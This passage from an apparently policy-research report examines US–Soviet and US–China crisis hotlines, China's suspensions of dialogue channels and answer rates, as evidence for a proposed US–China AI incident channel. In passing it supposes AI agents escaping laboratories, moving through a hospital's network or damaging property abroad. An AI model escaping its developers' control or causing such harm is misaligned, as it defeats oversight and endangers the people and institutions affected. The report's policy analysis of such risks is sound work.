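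The autumn of 1983 was more dangerous. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. Later that month a Soviet satellite system reported American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In November NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Some Soviet officials feared it might be cover for a real attack, and Soviet forces put some nuclear-capable aircraft on alert. The American and Soviet leaders are not known to have used the hotline over any of these events.

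The hotline did not reduce the risk of war during either the Petrov false alarm or Able Archer, for different reasons. Petrov had only minutes to assess the alarm, and a line between leaders could have helped only if his superiors had believed it and asked Washington about it. During Able Archer, the Americans did not realise how worried some Soviet officials were, so they saw no need to explain the exercise. The Soviets could have asked, but a government that suspects a surprise attack has little reason to believe a denial from the suspected attacker. Historians disagree about how close the exercise came to causing a war.

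### How much did it matter?

Two weeks after the 1967 war, Johnson told Kosygin at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, that their hotline messages had "managed to alleviate the situation". Simon and Simon find only partial support for his claim. They point out that Kosygin also used the hotline to inform, stall and threaten, and gave it no special status. At Glassboro, Kosygin rejected Johnson's proposal for yearly summits because Johnson could use the hotline whenever he wanted to talk.

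They also think the line's speed can be a drawback. On 10 June, Boris Sedov, a KGB officer in Washington, had orders to find out over lunch how the Americans would respond if Soviet forces intervened. The leaders finished their exchange before lunch began. If the exchange had gone badly, Kosygin would have had to decide without Sedov's report.

Miller accepts that states can use hotlines to make threats, but still calls them "an insurance policy worth having" and "a prudent, low-cost preparation". Advocates of an AI channel make the same argument. It is reasonable as a judgement about cost, but the historical record cannot confirm it, because nobody can know whether a war would have happened without the hotline.

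Simon and Simon count eleven episodes during the Cold War in which either side used the line. The record provides very little evidence about e, the share by which an answered channel reduces the danger. If each episode had carried a 20% chance of catastrophe, as the break-even calculation assumed for AI crises, the chance of getting through all eleven by luck alone would have been about 9%, but most were probably far less dangerous than that. The superpowers also avoided war in 1968 and 1983 without using the line.

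The hotline is more informative about r, the answer rate. In June 1967 Johnson replied to each of Kosygin's messages within about five hours, and on the most dangerous day neither side took longer than 75 minutes to reply. This answer rate is far higher than the 30% assumed for an AI channel, but both leaders wanted to talk.

### The conditions behind the answers

Fear of another missile crisis led Washington and Moscow to agree on the hotline, which they had been discussing without result. Washington and Beijing have not had a comparable scare over AI. The break-in at Hugging Face worried officials but did not bring the two countries close to war.

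The people using the line could also act on what they read. The Soviet leadership met throughout the 1967 war, and Kosygin could order his diplomats to contact Damascus. Johnson had McNamara, Helms and Thompson in the room on 10 June, and an official left the meeting to pressure the Israeli ambassador.

The hourly tests kept the equipment working, but thousands of them never revealed that the circuit from Moscow ended at the Pentagon and did not reach the White House. A rehearsal that required the president's staff to receive a message would have revealed the problem before the war.

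Rare use also helped keep the hotline important. The superpowers handled most problems through other channels, and from 1972 their navies had a separate agreement for dangerous encounters at sea. A hotline message therefore got a leader's attention, which it might not have if one had arrived every week. This is another argument for the tiered AI channel that Elmgren and Koh envisage.

Finally, neither government shut the line down when relations were bad, whereas Chinese officials have sometimes not answered the phone in a crisis. The hotline stayed open through the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan. In November 1983 the Soviets walked out of talks on nuclear missiles in Europe, but eight months later they signed the agreement to add fax machines to the hotline.

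## US–China hotlines in actual crises

Since 1998 the United States and China have set up links between their presidents, defence ministers, regional commanders and cybercrime officials. Yet Chinese leaders refused or delayed American calls after a bombing in 1999, a mid-air collision in 2001 and the shooting down of a balloon in 2023. They did talk in late 2020, when they feared that the United States was about to attack.

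### The links and how officials use them

The presidential hotline grew out of a 1996 confrontation in the Taiwan Strait. The two countries' foreign ministers announced it in April 1998, and Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin first used it that May to discuss India's nuclear tests.

The military line took longer. American defence officials proposed one in the early 2000s, but the two sides didn't agree on it until February 2008, after a year of disputes over a Chinese antisatellite test and a cancelled US Navy visit to Hong Kong. In *Seatbelts for Speeders*, Freeman and McFarland (2026) see a pattern in which China tends to break off contact during a crisis and negotiate new arrangements for it afterwards.

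In 2015 the two militaries added video to the Defense Telephone Link and chose it to carry the notices of major military activities they had agreed to exchange in 2014. A separate cybercrime hotline followed in 2016 and is the closest of all these links in subject to the AI incident channel.

Calls between theatre commanders, who run each country's forces in a region, are the newest addition. In November 2023 a Pentagon spokeswoman, Sabrina Singh, announced that they would resume. According to the Azerbaijani news site Haqqin, she added that the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, would meet his Chinese counterpart once it was clear who that was. China had dismissed its defence minister the month before and had not yet named a successor. Theatre commanders held their first video call in September 2024. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* describes contact over the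 reopened military line as limited.

In practice, the two sides arrange calls on the Defense Telephone Link in advance rather than simply picking up a phone. One side requests a call and names the people who would speak, and the other accepts, proposes another time or declines. Elmgren and Koh put the required notice at 48 hours. Staff usually settle the subject before the principals speak, and both sides need interpreters.

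In September 2021, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a Senate committee an unusually exact account of how one call with China was arranged. The Chinese asked for it on 31 December 2020, a Pentagon official held a preliminary call with them on 6 January, and Milley spoke to his counterpart on 8 January. The process took eight days even with both sides willing.

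### Belgrade, 1999

Shortly before midnight on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said its planners had meant to strike a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong location. Crowds threw stones at the US embassy in Beijing, and the ambassador could not leave for several days.

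Clinton tried to telephone Jiang, who would not take the call. Clinton apologised in public and in writing instead, but Chinese state media did not report the American apologies for several days. Beijing suspended military contacts in the meantime. The two presidents spoke on 14 May, a week after the bombing.

The telephone call did not end the dispute. In June the American envoy Thomas Pickering went to Beijing to explain in detail how the mistake had happened, but the Chinese government rejected his explanation. To settle the matter, the United States agreed in July to pay $4.5 million to the victims and their families, and in December to pay $28 million for the building, while China agreed to pay $2.87 million for the damage to American diplomatic property.

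This case most resembles an accident in which an American company's AI agent damages something in China. The Americans had caused the harm and said it was unintentional. Their president wanted to tell China so right away but could not get through for a week, and many Chinese people still think the bombing was deliberate. An AI company might be able to offer better proof than Pickering had, such as logs of its agent's actions, but Chinese experts would have to be willing to examine them.

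### The EP-3 collision, 2001

On the morning of 1 April 2001, a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter about 110 kilometres from the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The American crew of 24 made an emergency landing at a military airfield on Hainan, where Chinese soldiers detained them.

Joseph Prueher, the US ambassador in Beijing, was a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers. He phoned the foreign ministry, which took 12 hours to answer, according to Freeman and McFarland. American diplomats first saw the crew on the night of 3 April, more than two days after the landing.

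The National Interest's *Hotline Diplomacy is No Cold War Relic* says instead that the Bush administration made twelve calls and the Chinese snubbed every one. The article cites no source, and its claim is hard to reconcile with Prueher reaching the ministry and then negotiating with it for ten days. A delay of 12 hours is more believable.

Nobody seems to have used the presidential line. President George W. Bush and Jiang each made public statements, while the two governments negotiated through Prueher. The negotiations ended on 11 April with an American letter that expressed regret over Wang's death and said the United States was "very sorry" the aircraft had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. The crew left the next day, and the disassembled aircraft followed in July. An ordinary embassy channel resolved the crisis, although it was useless in the first half-day.

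### The balloon, 2023

A Chinese high-altitude balloon entered American airspace over Alaska on 28 January 2023 and drifted across the country. Washington called it a surveillance device, and Beijing said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course. An American fighter shot it down off South Carolina at 2:39 p.m. on 4 February.

Immediately afterwards the Pentagon asked for a secure call between Austin and China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, but Wei declined. Freeman and McFarland write that the Americans had understood the Defense Telephone Link to exist for exactly this kind of event. The Chinese defence ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

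In the 2023 balloon episode, the Pentagon requested a call after the shoot-down, and somebody in Beijing received the request, considered it and refused, so a better telephone or a larger staff would have made no difference. The National Interest gives a misleading account in which Austin made urgent calls while the balloon was still overhead and telephones rang for hours in empty rooms. The image of the ringing telephones echoes a complaint about the hotline made in 2021 by Kurt Campbell, President Biden's chief adviser on Asia.

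Diplomats kept talking throughout. The State Department had protested to the Chinese embassy on 1 February, and the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Munich two weeks after the shoot-down. But the defence ministers did not speak again until April 2024, and by then China had replaced its minister twice.

### Milley's calls, 2020 and 2021

In October 2020 American intelligence indicated that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. The presidential election was days away, relations were very poor, and some people in Beijing apparently thought that President Trump might start a conflict to win. On 30 October Milley called General Li Zuocheng, chief of the Chinese military's Joint Staff Department. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported in *Peril* (2021) that Milley told Li the American government was stable and would not attack.

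Li's side asked for the second conversation, which took place on 8 January 2021. By then, a crowd of Trump's supporters had stormed the US Capitol. Li wanted to know whether the United States was stable, and Milley told him that it was.

Freeman and McFarland credit participants in unofficial Track II talks with passing Chinese fears on to the Pentagon before the first call, so that Milley knew what he needed to deny. The Americans had no such warning of Soviet fears during the Able Archer exercise of 1983.

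It is harder to say what the calls prevented. China did not attack anyone in those months, but no public evidence shows that it would have done so without Milley's assurances. The calls do show that Chinese officers will use the military line, and even ask for it, when they want to know what the United States is about to do. After the balloon incident, by contrast, Beijing already knew what had happened, and Austin could only have added an American justification.

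When *Peril* revealed the calls, Trump and several Republican politicians accused Milley of treason, although Milley testified that the defence secretary had directed the first call and that officials had coordinated both. An American general who wants to reassure a Chinese counterpart now has reason to worry about how the call will look at home.

### Why Beijing does not answer

Analysts give three main explanations for Chinese silence, and each fits some of the cases better than others.

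One problem with the hotlines is that the Chinese officials who receive a call have no authority to speak. Freeman and McFarland describe a system in which decisions come from the top and a junior official who talked to a foreign government could be accused of foreign influence. Nobody therefore wants to say anything until the Communist Party's leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days.

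The 12-hour wait in 2001 is consistent with this. So is a smaller incident in December 2016, when a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. The crew acknowledged the US Navy's radio requests for its return and then ignored them, as one would expect if sailors were allowed to acknowledge messages but not discuss them. China returned the drone five days later. But a lack of authority explains delay much better than refusal. The defence ministry gave a reason for rejecting Austin's call, so someone had plainly decided to reject it by then.

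The second explanation is that Chinese leaders find silence useful. Chinese strategists have written for some 25 years about controlling how a crisis escalates, including by raising the stakes, and articles by Chinese experts treat crises as chances to show resolve and gain bargaining power. On this view, an early call gives up an advantage because it reduces the other side's uncertainty without getting anything in return. The EP-3 case offers some support, since China held the crew for 11 days and released them after it had a letter of regret. However, strategists' articles are weak evidence of what leaders were thinking on a particular day, and Jiang had a simpler motive in 1999, when a friendly conversation with Clinton would have looked weak while crowds were stoning the American embassy.

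The third explanation is that answering might imply that China accepted what the Americans were doing. Beijing objects to US surveillance flights and naval patrols near its coast, and a smooth procedure for handling accidents would make these operations safer and more normal. Some Chinese officials compare such procedures to seat belts for speeding drivers. This explanation fits the EP-3, an American aircraft gathering information close to China. It does not fit Belgrade, where no one was asking China to accept a routine operation, and it fits the balloon poorly because the intruder was Chinese.

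Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the Soviet Union could be open with Washington because the two were militarily equal, whereas China, as the weaker side, has less freedom to be candid. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing prioritizes building up and concealing its ability to retaliate over reassurance. If they are right, China should become more willing to talk as its forces grow, but the record so far is too short to tell.

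These explanations call for different remedies in an AI channel. If the problem is authority, the design of the channel can help. Ruhl proposes a text-based line, which would give a Chinese official time to consult superiors, with a way to acknowledge a message without formally replying to it. This would work well for a warning that contains technical details, since the recipient can act on it without answering. It would work less well for a question. When Americans radioed the Chinese ship in 2016, they received an acknowledgment but no answer.

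If China does not answer hotline calls because it fears legitimising American military operations, an AI channel has an advantage over a military one, since China could respond to a notice about an escaped AI agent without appearing to accept American spy planes. But if Chinese leaders think silence gives them bargaining power, changing the equipment or procedures will not make them answer.

### A rough answer rate

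The break-even calculation assumed that the other side would answer three calls in ten. The cases allow a crude check on that guess.

| American attempt | Link | Result | Answered in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, May 1999 | President to president | Answered after about a week | No |
| EP-3, April 2001 | Ambassador to foreign ministry | Answered after 12 hours | Doubtful |
| Election fears, October 2020 | Defense Telephone Link | Answered | Yes |
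| Visit of the US House speaker, Nancy Pelosi, to Taiwan, August 2022 | Defence secretary and Joint Chiefs chairman to their counterparts | No contact | No |
| Balloon, February 2023 | Defense Telephone Link | Refused | No |

The table leaves out Milley's second call, because China requested it, and the underwater drone incident, because the Americans seem not to have tried the telephone link. China answered one of the five attempts in time, or two if 12 hours is soon enough, so the response rate is 20% to 40%, with the assumed 30% in the middle. On the base figures, the effectiveness a channel needs to break even falls only from 1% at a 20% response rate to 0.5% at 40%.

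The estimate deserves very little confidence. With one success in five, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 72%, and that assumes the five cases are a random sample, which they are not. Unanswered calls are reported and studied more reliably than routine calls that settle a problem, which may never become public. Nearly all the accounts are also American. The one time China asked for the call, eight days passed before Milley spoke to Li, and a Chinese analyst could reasonably count that as a slow American response.

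How quickly a reply must come also depends on the danger. A reply after 12 hours would be adequate for a warning about a stolen pathogen but nearly useless against an AI agent moving through a hospital's network. None of the five cases shows that an unscheduled American call can reach a Chinese decision-maker within an hour, and even an hour may be too long for the fastest AI incidents.

Beijing took the call in October 2020, when it feared war, but refused one in 2023, when the danger of war was small. This eases one worry about the formula, which would overstate a channel's value if the other side answered in mild crises and ignored grave ones. One success is weak evidence for a rule, but it suggests that Beijing decides partly by what it hopes to learn, and not only by how angry it is.

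### The unsigned memorandum

The latest attempt to improve the military links came out of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI incident channel as part of the seventh item. According to a closing paragraph after the list, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

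Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, and Dong Jun, China's defence minister, had already agreed in Malaysia the previous autumn to set up channels between their forces. Freeman and McFarland called Hegseth's announcement a ritual that was unlikely to have any practical effect.

US and Chinese officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, led its delegation, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the Chinese one. The two sides discussed "additional channels" and quicker ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which reproduces the Pentagon's account and does not mention the memorandum. The Pentagon calls the meeting annual, but the Chinese defence ministry counted it as the fourth, six years after the two countries set up a working group on crisis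 communications.

By mid-November, Washington seemed mainly responsible for the delay. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News summarised a report in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, which cited three people familiar with the talks. They said the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about what the memorandum should cover, while Beijing seemed keen to finish it. This reverses the usual account, in which the United States is eager and China is reluctant, though the anonymous sources may have their own reasons for blaming Washington.

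A Chinese analyst quoted in the same report said a broader agreement would help the two countries manage crises involving nuclear weapons or a confrontation over Taiwan. He said the existing working groups could not cope with such crises because they are too junior and can deal only with tactical events, such as a close encounter between two ships. The Russian agency Interfax reported another source as saying that the two countries still had no institutionalised crisis management at the level of their top leaders.

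Trump and Xi did not announce a signing of the memorandum when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, in China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records an agreement to draw up an "action plan" for stable relations but does not mention the memorandum. Two weeks later, no signing had been reported. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), published on 3 December, describes slow progress in the talks and notes that Hegseth might soon visit China. Such a visit would be a natural occasion for a signing.

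Neither government has published a draft of the memorandum, so it is unclear whether it would change how the lines work. A clause that removed the 48-hour notice for emergencies, or named duty officers who may accept a message at any hour, would address real causes of delay, but a general promise to communicate would not. In February 2023, Wei turned down the call Austin wanted even though China already had an agreement that provided for it.

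## China's suspension of dialogue channels

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. China, which claims the island, began large military exercises around it on 4 August and fired missiles into nearby waters. The next day, with the exercises still under way, Beijing cancelled three sets of military talks with Washington and suspended cooperation on five other subjects. Unlike a refused call, a suspension can last through several crises.

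### The eight measures of August 2022

The official list is in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022).

| Channel | Kind | Beijing's action | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | Climate | Suspended | November 2022 |
| Counternarcotics | Law enforcement | Suspended | Agreed in November 2023; working group met in January 2024 |
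| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Military | Cancelled | January 2024 |
| Meetings on safety at sea | Military | Cancelled | April 2024 |
| Return of illegal immigrants | Law enforcement | Suspended | By mid-2024 |
| Talks between theatre commanders | Military | Cancelled | September 2024 |
| Transnational crime | Law enforcement | Suspended | Gradual, no single date |
| Legal assistance in criminal cases | Law enforcement | Suspended | No clear public date |

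All three channels that Beijing cancelled later resumed, even though "cancelled" sounds more final than "suspended". The choice of word probably depended on what Beijing was stopping. A translation in *ITOW* (2022), from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, describes the cancelled items as a phone call and two meetings, whereas the suspended ones were mostly continuing cooperation. The 1998 agreement behind the maritime meetings stayed in force.

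China's list of suspended channels did not include the embassies, the presidential line or the Defense Telephone Link, although American defence leaders still could not reach their counterparts. On 26 August, three weeks after the announcement, American and Chinese regulators signed an agreement on inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies. Without it, about 200 Chinese companies risked losing their listings on American stock exchanges. The two countries' foreign ministers met in New York in September.

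The Chinese foreign ministry called its measures justified and not excessive (Wang, 2022, *China cancels range of US exchanges after slapping sanctions on Pelosi*). Beijing stopped work on drugs, migrants and climate change, where Washington wanted its help, but kept financial talks that its own companies needed.

### How the channels returned

Climate talks resumed first, after Presidents Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022. Military talks took much longer, partly because of a dispute over US sanctions on Li Shangfu, who became China's defence minister in March 2023. The US had sanctioned him for buying Russian weapons. Beijing wanted the sanctions lifted before he met the US defence secretary, but Washington refused. China dismissed Li that October for unrelated reasons, and the next month the two presidents agreed at Woodside to restore military contacts.

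The maritime meetings have taken place twice a year since April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. Contact between the commanders most likely to face each other over Taiwan took longest. The September 2024 video call was with the head of China's Southern Theatre Command, but the Eastern Theatre Command is responsible for the Taiwan Strait. According to Hai's *Taiwan region must understand signals from the China-US theater commanders' meeting* (2026), the Eastern Theatre Command's commander, Yang Zhibin, first met his American counterpart in person at a conference in Canada that ended on 2 September 2026, four years after Pelosi's visit.

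In Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi said that cooperation on drugs, repatriation and online fraud had produced positive results and could go deeper, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

### Earlier and later breaks

Both governments have closed channels to punish each other.

| Suspended by | Trigger | Channel | Duration | Terms or events before return |
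|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, June 1989 | Killings around Tiananmen Square | Military contacts and high-level visits | Over four years for military contacts | President Clinton adopted a policy of engagement |
| US, April 2001 | EP-3 collision | Most military exchanges | About 20 months for defence talks | Presidents Bush and Jiang met in Texas |
| China, October 2008 | $6.5 billion arms sale to Taiwan | Military exchanges | Nearly 5 months | New US president; no promise on arms |
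| China, January 2010 | $6.4 billion arms sale to Taiwan | Military exchanges | About 8 months | A Chinese state visit approached; no promise on arms |
| China, May 2014 | US indictment of five Chinese officers for hacking | Cybersecurity working group | About 18 months, until a new dialogue replaced it | Presidents agreed to curb commercial hacking |
| China, August 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Eight channels | 3 to 25 months where dates are known | Presidents met in Bali and Woodside |
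| US, February 2023 | Chinese balloon | Secretary of state's visit to Beijing | Over 4 months | No public concession |
| China, July 2024 | Arms sales to Taiwan | Nuclear arms-control consultations | At least until Biden left office in January 2025 | Beijing demanded respect for its core interests |

Beijing has been responsible for most of the breaks in military dialogue since 2008, but Washington has also restricted contact. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush publicly suspended high-level visits, then secretly sent his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, to Beijing within a month. Since 2011, Congress has largely barred NASA from working directly with China.

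China suspended its nuclear consultations with the United States soon after they began. Officials met on 6 November 2023 for what The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales* describes as the first formal nuclear dialogue in almost five years. Liang (2024) reports in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* that Beijing then turned down an American offer of another round. US arms sales to Taiwan may have been only part of the reason. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US*, points to the disappointing results of earlier official and unofficial talks between the two countries' experts. Those results may have given Beijing less reason to continue.

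In November 2024, China's defence minister declined to meet the US defence secretary. In *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, Robertson (2024) calls this the first such breakdown in a year. Days earlier, Biden and Xi had issued their statement on AI and nuclear weapons. An agreement on AI between presidents can therefore coexist with a break between defence ministers, although a statement is easier to preserve than a channel because it doesn't require anyone to respond.

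China does not always suspend talks after US arms sales to Taiwan. The $11 billion package of December 2025 was the largest ever for Taiwan, and China responded angrily. Yet officers from both countries held maritime safety talks in Hawaii the following May, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Beijing decides case by case, so suspensions are hard to predict.

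### Why Beijing stops talking

Beijing treats dialogue as dependent on the political relationship. When it halted the nuclear consultations, it said that US arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024). Freeman and McFarland explain that Chinese leaders regard American interest in crisis procedures as a distraction and want Washington to address what they see as the root cause of instability, its failure to respect China's political system and core interests.

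China has applied the same principle to Taiwan itself for a decade. Official talks and communication mechanisms across the strait stopped in 2016 over Taiwan's status, the dispute that could start a war. The Democratic Progressive Party had come to power in Taipei and would not endorse the "1992 Consensus", under which Beijing says both sides accept that there is one China. In Xinhua's *Mainland says Taiwan's DPP shifts blame for halt of cross-Strait dialogue* (2026), a mainland spokeswoman blames the party for removing the foundation of the dialogue and says talks can resume if Taipei accepts that foundation.

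American officials usually argue that governments need crisis channels most when relations are bad. This is sound advice for preventing accidents, but the United States does not always follow it. In 2023, Secretary of State Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing because of the Chinese balloon found over the United States, even though the two countries then had something urgent to discuss. American politicians, like Chinese ones, can look weak if they hold a friendly meeting during a dispute.

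Beijing's position makes some sense if American provocation is the main source of danger. Talking as usual after a provocation would suggest that provoking China carries no penalty. But cancelling maritime safety talks is a poor penalty, because Chinese sailors benefit from avoiding collisions as much as American ones do. Hai comes close to the American argument in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, writing that communication is neither compromise nor concession and that disagreement over Taiwan makes it more necessary. He wrote this when relations were improving, however, and it is unclear whether Beijing would accept the argument in a crisis.

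### Did suspension win concessions?

China's suspensions of dialogue in 2008 and 2010 did not stop US arms sales to Taiwan. In 2011 President Barack Obama refused to sell the island the new F-16 fighters it wanted and offered to upgrade its old ones instead. Chinese pressure may have influenced him, but President Trump approved new F-16s in 2019. The 2014 suspension also did not persuade Washington to drop its charges against the Chinese officers.

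In 2020 the US government imposed trade restrictions on a forensic institute run by China's police ministry, over surveillance in Xinjiang. Chinese officials said this obstructed cooperation against narcotics, which Beijing suspended in 2022 over Taiwan. Washington removed the institute from its restricted list in November 2023, just as Beijing agreed to resume that cooperation. This is the clearest concession in the series, but it had little to do with the Taiwan dispute, and Beijing obtained no promise that American politicians would stay away from the island.

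A threat to close a channel may work better than closing it. On 12 September 2026, sources told the Japanese agency Kyodo that China would cancel that month's summit if Washington approved new arms sales to Taiwan beforehand. Trump badly wanted the summit, according to The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales*, and it went ahead. In late November, a $14 billion package was still awaiting his approval. The delay cannot be credited entirely to China's threat, because Trump had already called arms sales "a very good negotiating chip" and may have been holding the package back as leverage.

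If this pattern holds, Beijing is most likely to suspend the channels that Washington visibly values. A president who advertises an AI channel as a personal achievement gives Beijing more reason to threaten to suspend it.

### When availability falls as danger rises

A dialogue channel that closes whenever a crisis is likely is worth much less as insurance than its average availability suggests. Between January 2008 and November 2026, China's three breaks in regular military talks lasted about 33 months in total, counting the last break as ending when the maritime meetings resumed, so the talks were open about 85% of the time. But the table shows how the share of crises that would occur while the talks are open falls if crises are more likely during a suspension.

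| Monthly chance of a crisis during a suspension, compared with other months | Share of crises in which the channel is open |
|---|---|
| The same | 85% |
| Three times as high | 65% |
| Ten times as high | 36% |

If someone with authority would answer 60% of calls on an open channel, average availability gives an overall answer rate of 51%, but the rate in the last row of the table is only 22%. Using the lower rate raises the effectiveness a $20 million channel needs to break even from 0.4% to 0.9%. The multiples are guesses, but a cheap channel still looks worthwhile under the worst of them.

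The discount also depends on which danger is involved. An AI agent can escape from a laboratory, or a criminal group can steal a model, even when relations are good, so these risks need not rise with tension over Taiwan, but the risk of unintended war does. During military exercises around the island, even a harmless intrusion by a runaway agent could look like preparation for an attack. The channel is therefore most likely to be closed during a crisis in which a quick explanation would be most valuable.

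### Would the AI channel survive a Taiwan crisis?

Godek and Elmgren argue that the two countries can sustain a dialogue when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in it. The maritime safety talks, which they use as a model, were regular and narrow, and working officers handled much of the detail, but Beijing still cancelled them in 2022. The talks had been among the first military contacts to resume in 2010, so these features may do more to speed up a channel's recovery than to prevent its suspension.

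An older case shows that low rank does not guarantee a channel's survival either. American and Chinese ambassadors began regular talks in Geneva in 1955, when their governments did not recognise each other. The talks stopped in December 1957 because Washington wanted to replace its ambassador with a more junior diplomat and Beijing would not accept him. They resumed in Warsaw in September 1958, during a crisis over Taiwan's offshore islands. In June 1962, when Beijing feared an invasion from Taiwan, the American ambassador used the talks to tell Beijing that the United States would not support one.

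Freeman and McFarland recommend quiet meetings like the Warsaw talks, although they note that those talks were reportedly little more than "structured shouting matches". The talks survived because both governments used them to learn each other's intentions and neither had to present them as a sign of friendship.

The audit agreement of August 2022 suggests that direct benefit to China matters more to a channel's survival than technical staff or narrow scope. The cybersecurity working group also had a specialised subject, but it exposed Beijing to American complaints about hacking and offered little in return. Its suspension, which was unrelated to Taiwan, may be the closest precedent for an AI channel. An American indictment of Chinese engineers for stealing an AI model could close the AI channel even without a crisis over Taiwan.

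Beijing's view of the AI dialogue also makes the dialogue vulnerable to suspension. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a commentary on Chinese technology policy, compares China's approach to the earlier AI talks with its approach to climate talks, which Beijing treated as both technical discussions and a pillar of the wider relationship. If Beijing still sees AI talks this way, it could suspend the SI Dialogue in a Taiwan crisis for the same reason it suspended climate talks in 2022.

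Linking the AI dialogue to trade talks may help protect it from suspension. In November 2026 United Daily News reported that the two governments had scheduled their next AI dialogue for the 27th and were preparing it within their trade consultations, although the report does not establish whether the meeting took place. Economic officials kept talking after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the US Treasury secretary met China's vice-premier in Zurich in January 2023. But the link could also allow a trade dispute to interrupt the AI dialogue, even if a dispute over Taiwan did not.

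In a serious Taiwan crisis, Beijing would probably postpone the dialogue's meetings. It might leave the incident channel formally open, as it did with the Defense Telephone Link in 2022, but not respond. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing now that technical alerts will continue during any suspension of the dialogue, and by assigning separate staff to handle them. This exemption would be easier for Beijing to honour if an alert required only an acknowledgement and the channel had already helped a Chinese company or hospital.

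The AI channel may soon face its first test. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, said in November that the decision on the $14 billion package could follow the G20 summit in December, according to *Expert*, a report by the Bulgarian news site Fakti. If Trump approves the package, Beijing will have to decide whether to suspend the AI channel, as it did climate talks in 2022, or keep cooperating, as it did when it signed an audit agreement three weeks after that suspension.

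## Agreements on encounters at sea and the moral hazard objection

Some Chinese officials and scholars object that effective crisis channels would make a collision off the Chinese coast easier to contain, so the US Navy could operate there more often at less risk. Freeman and McFarland sum up this view as "seatbelts for speeders", a phrase they do not attribute to any particular official. In 2021, Chinese defence ministry spokesman Tan Kefei made the related complaint that Washington should not "claim that it wants to set up a hotline" while it kept adding forces in the region (Carnegie Endowment, 2021).

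The complaint is partly the familiar worry that agreements on encounters at sea legitimise American operations. It is also about moral hazard, since protection may lead people to take so many extra risks that total harm does not fall.

In *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, a study for the Pentagon's National Defense University, Redden and Saunders (2012) argue that Chinese crews harass American surveillance ships and aircraft to make their missions riskier, in the hope that Washington will cut them back. An agreement that removed the risk would also remove this deterrent. One Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about its people's safety, "but we care about national security more".

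Americans can have the opposite fear, that an agreement would embolden China. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012), by a retired navy captain who worked at the Pentagon during the 1998 negotiations, warns that a deal on the Soviet model would raise the Chinese navy's prestige and perhaps its budget. With AI, the worry extends to companies, because a developer might supervise its agents less carefully if it expected diplomats to explain any accident to Beijing.

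### The US–Soviet agreement of 1972

For much of the 1960s, American and Soviet crews flew low over each other's ships and blocked each other's way. In 1967 their warships collided in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. The damage was slight, but Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, suggested that American captains might be allowed to use their weapons in future (Griffiths 2010, *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*). Washington proposed talks in 1968, Moscow accepted in late 1970, and the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

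The agreement tells captains to keep far enough away to avoid a collision, to stay out of the other navy's formations and to use agreed signals. They may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights at another ship's bridge. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. The Federation of American Scientists says that each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything dangerous to ships or aircraft, and sends complaints through naval attachés. The Soviets had also wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans refused, according to historian Richard Moss's article for the U.S. Naval Institute. The two navies never settled the point.

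Delegations from the US and Soviet navies met every year to review the previous year's incidents. The meetings continued even when relations were poor. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations against the USS *Harlan County* in the Barents Sea. The navy's chief considered postponing the review in Moscow, but a Pentagon lawyer pointed out that the review was the place to seek redress. The Americans went but skipped the more lavish entertainment (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*).

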